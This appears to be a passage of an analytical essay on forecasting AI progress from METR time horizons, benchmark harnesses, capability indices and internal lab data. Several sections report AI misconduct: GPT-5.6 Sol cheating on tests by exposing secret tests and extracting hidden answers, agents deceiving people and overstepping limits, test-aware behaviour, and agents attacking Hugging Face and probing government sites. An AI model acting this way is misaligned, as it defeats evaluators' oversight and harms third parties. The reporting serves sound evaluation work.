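The larger problem was a shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the others. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, called the measurement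 "extremely noisy."

By May, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

### The same data with three growth rates

The January release gave three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on the first year of the data. The next table converts them into yearly growth with the formula 2^(365/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in days. It then applies each rate to the 320-minute horizon listed in the January table for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025.

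| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

The forecasts range from half a working week to more than two weeks, although they all start from the same model and use the same measurements. Over two years, the highest forecast would be more than 20 times the lowest.

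The 196-day figure also uses results from two versions of the test. METR did not run the oldest models on the new tasks, so it combined their old values with the new values for later models. The resulting doubling time was exactly the same as the old one, though the points fitted a straight line slightly less well, as one would expect if progress had sped up.

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues had already noted that the pace might have changed, with the horizon doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six models supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong. The post's author reads the January release as showing growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 110 days. Forecasters have to choose between a long window, which includes years when developers trained models differently, and a short one, which has so few models that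 one unusual release can change the slope.

A single release can do little to show which of the three trends is right. Opus 4.6, for example, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In that time, task length would rise to about 7 hours on the slowest trend, 8 on the middle one and almost 10 on the fastest. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, above all three forecasts, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours includes them all.

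The choice of window still affected forecasts made at the time. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 12 hours, even the 196-day trend would reach about 38 hours by the end of December, and the 131-day trend would reach about 68.

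A forecast that starts from the newest record may start too high, because when measurements are this noisy, the highest result is more likely than the others to have been inflated by luck. A line fitted through all recent models gives a safer starting level.

The jump to reasoning models in late 2024 also affects which trend to use for a one-year forecast. The 196-day trend starts long before the jump. The 89-day trend fits the later period better, but much of it may reflect the jump itself, which will not happen again next year. The 131-day trend is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, with the other two as a rough range.

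### Who supplied the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's human measurements relied on an exceedingly small and biased sample of its own peers. The sample is certainly small, at about four attempts per task, and people who work near an AI research group in Berkeley may not resemble software engineers in general.

If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time changes only if the proportional error depends on the length of the task. Suppose the times for one-minute tasks are right, the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, and the error grows steadily in between. The horizon would then have doubled 7.9 times over that range, instead of the 8.9 times METR counts. A doubling time of 131 days would become 148 days, and yearly growth would fall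 from 6.9 times to 5.5 times.

The opposite error is also possible. METR averages only the successful attempts, so if slower workers give up on hard tasks, the average for those tasks is too short. Most of the tasks above eight hours have estimated times, so nobody can tell from the data which error is larger for the longest tasks.

The level is uncertain in any case, because skilled people work at different speeds. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a specialist in the particular field could be up to ten times faster, and that METR understood this. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months on the 131-day trend. A company forecasting when a model can do a job that takes one of its own experts two days would have to allow for that delay.

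### Success half the time

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, considers a 50% success rate too low a standard. He writes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that unreliability is the central weakness of generative AI and that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address it. He also disputes the claim that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart, because METR's tasks were too easy to measure the model at 50% success but still hard enough to measure it at 80% or 95%.

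METR also publishes a version of the chart for an 80% success rate. Naam reports that Mythos Preview reached 4 hours on that chart. Witkin, who criticizes the method, agrees that models improve at a similar rate on both charts and that the only difference is the much shorter task lengths on the 80% chart.

The next table shows how much shorter the horizon would be at stricter levels, using the slope from the earlier example (β = 0.7) and a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The last column is the time until models reach 16 hours at the stricter level, if horizons double every 131 days.

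| Success rate | Horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | none |
| 80% | 4 hours | 9 months |
| 95% | 52 minutes | 18 months |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 28 months |

The last two rows depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, since METR has too few runs to measure a failure rate of 1% directly. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* considers a different shape, in which a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. This would give Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with 15 from METR's curve. It would give the 16-hour model horizons of 71 minutes at 95% and 14 minutes at 99%. The estimates from the two shapes differ by about a third, which is small compared with the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons.

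At its 50% horizon, a model reliably solves many tasks and reliably fails many others, rather than having an even chance on each one. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated runs of the same model on the same task. The runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if each run were an independent draw from METR's curve. This consistency weakens Marcus's point for a user who has learned which tasks the model reliably solves and which it reliably fails. It also makes running the model again less likely to turn a failure into a success.

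The agreement between runs is also relevant to the half-life idea, which explains an S-shaped curve by a steady risk of failure in each minute. Such a curve could also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks at every length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that repeated runs, unlike horizon curves, can distinguish between these explanations.

Marcus is right that horizons at stricter success levels stay measurable for longer as AI systems improve. At this slope, the 80% horizon stays within the range of METR's task lengths for about two doublings after the 50% horizon has exceeded it. That makes the 80% series more useful for a forecast in late 2026.

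### Realistic tasks and the update of November 2026

Witkin also calls the tasks contrived and unrealistic, though he credits METR with being open about this. The 2025 paper lists several systematic differences between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. No task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. METR also rated the tasks on sixteen factors that make real work messy, such as unclear scope. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the average as 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8.

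Models may improve faster on METR's tasks than in ordinary work, because developers train them on problems that a program can check, and METR's tasks are of that kind. If so, messiness lowers some models' horizons by a larger factor than others', and leaving it out distorts the trend. Companies' internal records give direct evidence of progress in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had a 46% success rate on real research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March.

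METR had begun to use other kinds of task by September. It had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release and tested it on five tasks (METR, 2026). One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Another was a dataset of conceptual arguments, which is difficult because it requires reasoning about questions whose answers a program can't check.

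A broader update followed on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development, and concluded that these abilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the earlier suite and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially.

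The models did much worse on work that needs judgement. In one task they designed new evaluations of AI systems, as METR's own staff do, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another task the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The result for evaluation design is hard to use in a forecast, because models that produce zero useful designs could be one generation or ten generations away from producing a good one. A second zero next year would not reveal slow improvement. METR could learn more from a graded score, such as the hours of editing a design would need before a researcher could use it.

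The update does show that no single horizon describes all of the work in AI research. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because their value may become clear only after months. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results. A forecast that models will complete week-long programming tasks by a certain date does not imply that they will also choose week-long projects well by then.

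The longer tasks could also distort the trend line. Their human completion times are estimates, according to Newsroom America, and if those estimates are too long, models measured on the new tasks will seem to have improved more than they have. Before joining the old and new results, a forecaster should compare models that METR has measured on both sets of tasks, as METR did for 14 models in January.

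### Where longer does not mean harder

All of these calculations assume that doubling the length of a task makes it harder by the same amount, however long the task was to begin with. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

One variant of METR's formula replaces the term log₂(t) with a flexible curve that can bend anywhere to fit the data but never falls. The curve converts human time into difficulty for AI and is the same for all models. A second version also includes a separate difficulty for each task, estimated from which models solved it, and accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family.

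The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for a model. A model therefore needs only a small improvement to move from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30, and a much larger one to move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

To check that the bend was real, the researchers divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results in the fifth. Both of their versions did better than METR-style straight lines on all twelve scores they used to judge the predictions. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, all the methods gave nearly the same curves.

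The flat stretch therefore has little effect on current values, but it changes what the trend line means. Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each model an ability score as well as a horizon. After rescaling, the ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore accurately show how ability has grown, but with labels in minutes that are somewhat wrong in the middle.

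The labels on the longest tasks matter most for extrapolation, and METR's tasks end at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of task length should continue beyond that. Suppose that models with a 16-hour horizon gain as much ability next year as three doublings have required so far. If each doubling of task length beyond 16 hours adds as much difficulty as before, the horizon becomes 128 hours. If each doubling adds twice as much difficulty, the same gain in ability raises the horizon to only 45 hours. If each adds half as much, the horizon becomes 1,024 hours, or about half a working year.

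A month-long project may consist of many day-long pieces that a model can already do, in which case length adds little difficulty. Or it may depend on early decisions whose mistakes appear only weeks later. Testers can find out only by building month-long tasks and running models on them. These tasks are expensive because somebody has to be paid to work on each for a month.

### Converting index points into hours

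METR has not measured every model, so forecasters often estimate a missing horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam describes a rule of thumb that others had observed: among the models METR measured, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. If H₀ is the horizon of a model that METR has measured and ΔE is the other model's lead in ECI points, the estimate is

H = H₀ × 2^(ΔE/5).

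A model 10 points above Mythos Preview, with its 80% horizon of 4 hours, would have a horizon of 16 hours.

By the same rule, Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings of the horizon a year, or one every 130 days, which almost exactly matches METR's trend since 2023. For the horizon to double every 89 days, the index would have to rise by more than 20 points a year, faster than it has risen from any of the starting points in the previous section. Doubling every 196 days would require a rise of only 9 points a year. The match gives some support to the middle trend, but the two measures are not independent, because the rule comes from METR's horizons for many of the same models.

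Nguyen and Fithian's result helps explain why the rule works. Both the ECI and METR's method estimate a model's ability from which tasks it solves, so their estimates should rise together in nearly a straight line.

Small errors in the index produce large errors in the estimated horizon. An error of 3 points, about the width of the interval on either side of a new model's score, changes the horizon by a factor of 1.5. The 2.7 points that GPT-5.5 Pro gained when Epoch AI refitted the index would lengthen its estimated horizon by 45%. The figure of five points per doubling is also uncertain. The index rose by 17 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which at five points per doubling means the horizon grew by a factor of 11. The factor would be 19 at four points per doubling and 7 at six.

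Benjamin Todd applied the conversion to the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, and estimated that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is probably at a 50% success rate, since Naam's comparison implies around 9 hours at 80%. The estimate also assumes that a point on the AECI is equivalent to a point on the ECI, and that the conversion still holds for models stronger than those used to derive it.

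The second assumption is the weaker one. A year of progress at 14 points would raise the 80% horizon from 4 hours to 28, close to the length of METR's longest tasks. Most tasks near that length have only estimated human times. For models beyond that point, the rule still gives a number of hours, but the suite has no tasks long enough to test it. Epoch AI's new statistical method may also change the unit, so a forecaster who uses the new scores has to refit the number of points per doubling.

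## What one new model shows: jumps, test limits and release dates

When a new model scores far above the trend line, a forecaster has to decide how much of the rise is real and whether to change next year's forecast. Part of the rise may come from the test, because a score also depends on the harness, the computing budget for each attempt, the effort testers put into elicitation and the rule for scoring the model's actions. Two OpenAI models from 2026 give an idea of how large these effects can be.

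### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays puzzle games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Its score depends partly on how many actions it takes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, published on the same day in September.

The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this compaction), so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model computes before it acts.

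| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's score depended heavily on reasoning effort with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Testers who had varied only the computing budget could easily have concluded that the model's limit was not far above 63%.

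Cost also affects whether anyone would use the model for such work. The runs with the adapter cost between about $17,000 and $23,000, less than any run with the Standard harness. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, so the roughly $18,800 spent on the 99.9% run would have paid for almost 1,500 human attempts.

OpenAI described the effect of the harness five weeks before Astra's launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no frontier model on the public leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI's harness retained the model's reasoning and used compaction.

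Many news reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its launch coverage. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 55 points. If the tripling OpenAI reported also applies to ARC Prize's figure for Sol, the score with retained reasoning rises from about 23% to 99.9%, or 77 points. Both jumps are very large, but the mixed comparison gives 92 points.

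The Standard harness is better for tracking a trend because older models have scores on it. The adapter is closer to what customers get when they use OpenAI's own tools. A forecaster who switches between them needs scores on both for at least one older model, to measure how much of the rise in scores comes from the switch.

Even the higher score measures a narrow ability. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions used by the people who completed the level, out of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI. But its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. The result is strong evidence that Astra learns closed systems quickly, but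 much weaker evidence of how it would handle open-ended work.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule can affect results even more than the harness. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. Sol sometimes exposed a task's secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

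The model's 50% horizon then depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is 4.6 doublings above the lowest. On the 131-day trend, that is 20 months of progress.

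All three ways of handling cheating have drawbacks. Counting it as failure, which is METR's standard practice, gives no credit for tasks the model might have solved honestly. Counting it as success rewards the model for exploiting a flaw in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the interval extends to more than five working years.

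Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable basis for judging risk, but a forecaster cannot use the conclusion as new evidence for the trend, because METR partly relied on the trend to reach it. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more independent check. Sol scored 1.4 points below Claude Fable 5 on it, or about a quarter of a doubling at five points per doubling, which suggests that 11.3 hours is somewhat low.

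The evaluation was not fully independent of OpenAI, because the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

Other models cheat too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that some apparent successes on long tasks turned out to be cheating. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to have completed it. If testers miss some of this cheating, they will overrate models most on the longest tasks. Those tasks affect the horizons of new models more than those of old ones, so undetected cheating makes the latest horizon too high and the trend too steep.

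Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are in a test, so their results may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Weighing a jump against the trend

Before anyone tests a new model, the trend already predicts roughly how good it will be. The measurement gives another estimate. A standard way to combine two uncertain estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation (a measure of typical error). If T is the trend's prediction and M is the measurement,

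estimate = (T/σ_T² + M/σ_M²) / (1/σ_T² + 1/σ_M²).

An estimate with half the standard deviation therefore gets four times the weight. Time horizons are easier to combine in doublings than in hours because their errors are roughly proportional to their length.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example because its measured horizon was well above the trend and very uncertain. The calculation needs four numbers:

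- On the 131-day trend from Claude Opus 4.5, the expected horizon was about 8 hours. Taking this as the starting point makes T zero.
- METR measured 12 hours, which is 0.58 doublings higher, so M is 0.58.
- The measurement's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.64 doublings. Such an interval is about 3.92 standard deviations wide, so σ_M is 0.93.
- For σ_T, the forecaster can borrow the 90% prediction interval that Epoch AI gave for its index in September. It was 8.8 points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.7 points, or about 0.5 doublings.

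The weights are 1/0.5² = 4 for the trend and 1/0.93² = 1.16 for the measurement. The combined estimate is

(4 × 0 + 1.16 × 0.58) / 5.16 = 0.13 doublings above the trend, or about 8.8 hours.

The measurement gets less than a quarter of the weight because it is so imprecise. If METR had had enough long tasks to narrow the interval to 8–18 hours, the measurement would get about three quarters of the weight, and the estimate would be almost 11 hours.

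In March, Cotra criticized her own forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, though she did not take the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally. Starting from 8.8 hours instead, the 196-day trend reaches 28 hours by the end of December and the 131-day trend reaches 50. Both are above her forecast, so she had good reason to raise it even after discounting the jump.

The formula assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions. For Opus 4.6, the interval extends about twice as far above 12 hours as below it, even when measured in doublings, so 8.8 hours is probably a little low. The formula also fails when the two estimates are too far apart. If a precise measurement is three doublings above the trend, either the test was faulty or the trend really broke, and the average fits neither case. The forecaster then has to find out which happened, for instance by looking for cheating or for a new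 training method like the one behind the first reasoning models.

### Why a record is usually too high

Luck can inflate a record result. Suppose three models all have a true horizon of 12 hours, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings. On average, the highest of the three results will be 0.76 doublings too high, which makes it about 20 hours. A forecaster who plots only the record will start next year's forecast more than three months ahead of the true level.

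The example assumes that the errors are independent. If METR has overestimated how long people need for certain tasks, the mistake raises the results of all models that solve them, without favouring the record-holder. Luck therefore has a smaller effect in reality than in the example.

Astra's 99.9% slightly exaggerates its performance because it is the best of six results, which average 98.3%. Astra scored lower at the two higher effort settings. The exaggeration is small because the six results are close together. Weighting by variance partly corrects this kind of exaggeration by moving an imprecise record score closer to the trend.

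Changes in the analysis can affect results as much as luck does. METR (2026) explains that its results have become more sensitive to analysis choices as models approach the limit of its tasks. The March correction lowered the latest values and, because it affected earlier models less, also made the trend less steep.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, and its scores started a long argument about whether AI progress had sped up. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* starts from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. The scores, read off Anthropic's chart, are about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview.

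Anthropic calculated the change in growth rate in two ways. With a break in the trend at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times). With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.28 times). The higher figure depends almost entirely on the difference between two models' scores, so a small error in either score changes it considerably.

The essay used the higher figure. Two months at 4.28 times the usual pace are worth about 8.6 months of normal progress. With a doubling every three months, that is 2.86 doublings. Starting from the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6, the horizon becomes

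12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours.

Each input is open to question. As the essay notes, a rise of 8 points would normally take about six months, not eight and a half. The three-month doubling time comes from the shortest window of METR's data, and the combined estimate for Opus 4.6 was below 12 hours. The next table shows the effect of changing these inputs one after another.

| Normal progress | Doubling time | Starting horizon | Result |
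|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 months | 3 months | 12 hours | 87 hours |
| 6.1 months | 3 months | 12 hours | 49 hours |
| 6.1 months | 131 days | 12 hours | 32 hours |
| 6.1 months | 131 days | 8.8 hours | 24 hours |

METR's own measurement of an early version of the model in March was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The last three results in the table fall within that interval, and the 87-hour figure is above it. However, the upper end of the interval is its least reliable part because METR has too few long tasks.

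Some evidence favoured a longer horizon. Forecasting AI Futures cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview had completed two out of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. But with only three tasks, two successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 10% and 99%. METR also reports that agents could by then complete tasks that would take a human weeks on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which they rebuild a complex program without seeing its source code. These tasks are easier than most long tasks because an agent can readily check its own progress.

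Others doubted that the model was far above the trend. Naam used a Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result. Forecasting AI Futures had not verified the conversion and noticed that at least one older model's score in his chart did not match the public number. Epoch AI's later trend line somewhat supports Naam's view. The line is at about 159.6 points when traced back to 7 April, so a score of 161 would be only five weeks ahead of it if the two scales matched. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same month, scored 161.7 on the public index. The jump was therefore much larger relative to Anthropic's earlier models than relative to the best models in the industry.

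The cause of the jump matters for next year's forecast. Anthropic attributed it to human research, not help from AI, but kept the details secret. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Anthropic had trained a larger model with around 10²⁷ FLOP. A single increase in size would make later models more capable without speeding up further improvement, whereas a faster pace of research would keep widening the gap to the old trend.

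The difference becomes very large within a year. As a thought experiment, Forecasting AI Futures assumed that the horizon would double every month from 87 hours, which gave 11,136 hours, or more than five working years, by the end of 2026. The author thought this unlikely and considered Mythos Preview a probable outlier. OpenAI said its agents still succeeded on only 35% of its own four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October. Those tasks are messier than METR's, but that success rate is still very far from a horizon of five working years.

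Evidence from later models about the pace of progress was mixed. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on Anthropic's old trend. On the public index, records continued to rise at 14 to 16 points a year, with GPT-6 Astra slightly above the trend line. But The Indian Express reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic found that the AECI, which includes unreleased models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's lower estimate from April, 1.86 times, was close to this, while the estimate of 4.28 times behind the 87 hours is well outside the interval. Progress at Anthropic therefore did accelerate, but by less than half as much as the highest estimate for Mythos Preview suggested.

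### Changes of lead

Release dates are informative even before anyone has tested the models carefully. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, and OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

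The lead changed once every 50 days on average. If changes came at random at this rate, the probability of a gap of at least three months would be e^(−91/50), or 16%, and of at least six months less than 3%. The actual gaps were more regular than that, so long gaps should be even rarer. Three months without a new leader would therefore be weak evidence that progress had slowed, while six months would be hard to attribute to chance.

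The number of changes in the lead is less informative about how much models improve. At 14 points a year, the index rises by about 2 points in 50 days, but a new model's score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Some of the 17 changes may have been ties, and a later edition of the index could rank the same models differently. Frequent changes also show that several companies are close together, which can happen whether progress is fast or slow.

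### When releases stop tracking capability

A growth rate calculated from dates is correct only if the dates all refer to the same stage, such as the end of training, the start of internal use, restricted access or public release.

Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of date can matter. Anthropic announced it 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6, so the 8-point gain between them is a rate of 48 points a year. Forecasting AI Futures notes that Anthropic had probably used the model internally for a while before the announcement. If a forecaster dated it one month earlier for this reason but left Opus 4.6 at its release date, the rate would rise to more than 90 points a year. Anthropic also gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The public had to wait until June for Claude Fable 5, so a chart of public models shows the jump two months later.

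OpenAI's delays differed in that some affected training itself. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in reinforcement learning meant for deployment, and says the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The pauses followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In late September, OpenAI announced another pause, this time in training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A few days later, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users authorised.

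Shelving a finished model and pausing training have opposite effects on a forecast. OpenAI already had GPT-6.1 Astra's capabilities in September, but the public series had no new point for them. If the company uses the same advances in its next release, the delayed progress will appear all at once and look like a jump. A pause in training delays the progress itself, and the effect may not appear in releases until months later. A two-week pause is also hard to detect, because two weeks of progress is about half a point on the index, or a tenth of a doubling of the time horizon, which is far less than the error in any single measurement.

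OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. That gap is only slightly longer than usual for the industry as a whole, so nobody could have recognised the shelved model or the pauses from the release dates alone. Outsiders also cannot infer from the November release when OpenAI resumed training, since a model can wait for months after its training ends. They cannot directly compare the new model's index score with GPT-6 Astra's 167 to see whether delayed progress arrived at once, because Epoch AI changed its statistical method two weeks before the release.

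Testing can add another delay. METR warns that it may measure a model some time after its release, or not at all. A gap on METR's chart can therefore mean that models stopped improving, that a company held back a model, or that METR had no time to test a released one.

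## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies' internal records cover the months before a model's public release, and include test scores for models that outsiders cannot use and logs of the work that staff give to AI agents. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine such records, and OpenAI and Google published some of their own. The results seem at first to conflict. Anthropic's models have been gaining index points almost twice as fast as before, yet by one calculation agents at OpenAI and Google reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person less than 20 minutes.

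### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and what might stop it. thezvi quotes METR's list of the material, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning over time, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but these didn't cover the most sensitive topics.

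Most of METR's team now believes that the pace of progress roughly doubled, though its members still disagree on some points, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries a German translation of METR's text. METR would not have expected a marked acceleration, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends partly on growth in training compute. Other inputs would have had to grow remarkably to double the pace.

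The main evidence is Anthropic's internal index, the AECI. Since October 2025, it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Todd thinks the AECI probably draws on more benchmarks than the public index.

Some press reports instead give a range of 1.3 to 3, which comes from a broader judgment by METR's staff. They judged that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the statistical uncertainty in the growth of the index, so the wider range is better for estimating how fast abilities are growing.

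### Estimating a change of slope

Analysts often estimate an acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a break:

score(t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

The score rises at rate b before the break at date t₀ and at rate b + c after it. The acceleration is the ratio (b + c)/b. In April, Anthropic estimated that the score rose 15.5 points a year before the break, which it placed at Claude Opus 4.5. If that estimate still holds, METR's ratio of 1.9 implies about 29 points a year after the break, with an interval of 23 to 43.

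METR's data included three models from 2026 that Anthropic had not released. These models have the most influence on the new slope because they are the latest in the series. If the earlier data fix the height of the line at the break, a model's weight is proportional to the square of its distance from the break. Suppose that Anthropic released four models 2, 4, 6 and 8 months after the break and that the unreleased ones came after 10, 11 and 12 months. The squares add up to 120 for the released models and 365 for the unreleased ones, so the unreleased models have three quarters of the weight. If the estimated acceleration is 1.7 times from the released models alone and 2.0 times from the unreleased ones, the combined estimate is 1.9 times.

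These dates are invented to illustrate a real effect. The system card (the technical document that comes with a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

Unreleased models have no release date, so they also raise the problem of dates from the previous section. If an analyst dates them by the end of training but dates all other models by release, the unreleased models appear too early on the chart and make the new slope too steep. In the example, moving the three models two months later lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.7. Using the same type of date for every model removes this error.

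The choice of break date can also cause problems, as Anthropic's two estimates for Claude Mythos Preview showed. By October there was a full year of later scores, so a single model could no longer affect the result as much. But an analyst who chooses the break after looking at the scores will find accelerations too easily, as Ho and colleagues' test on artificial data showed. The confidence interval does not account for this unless the analyst also treats the date as uncertain.

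### Catching up or moving the frontier

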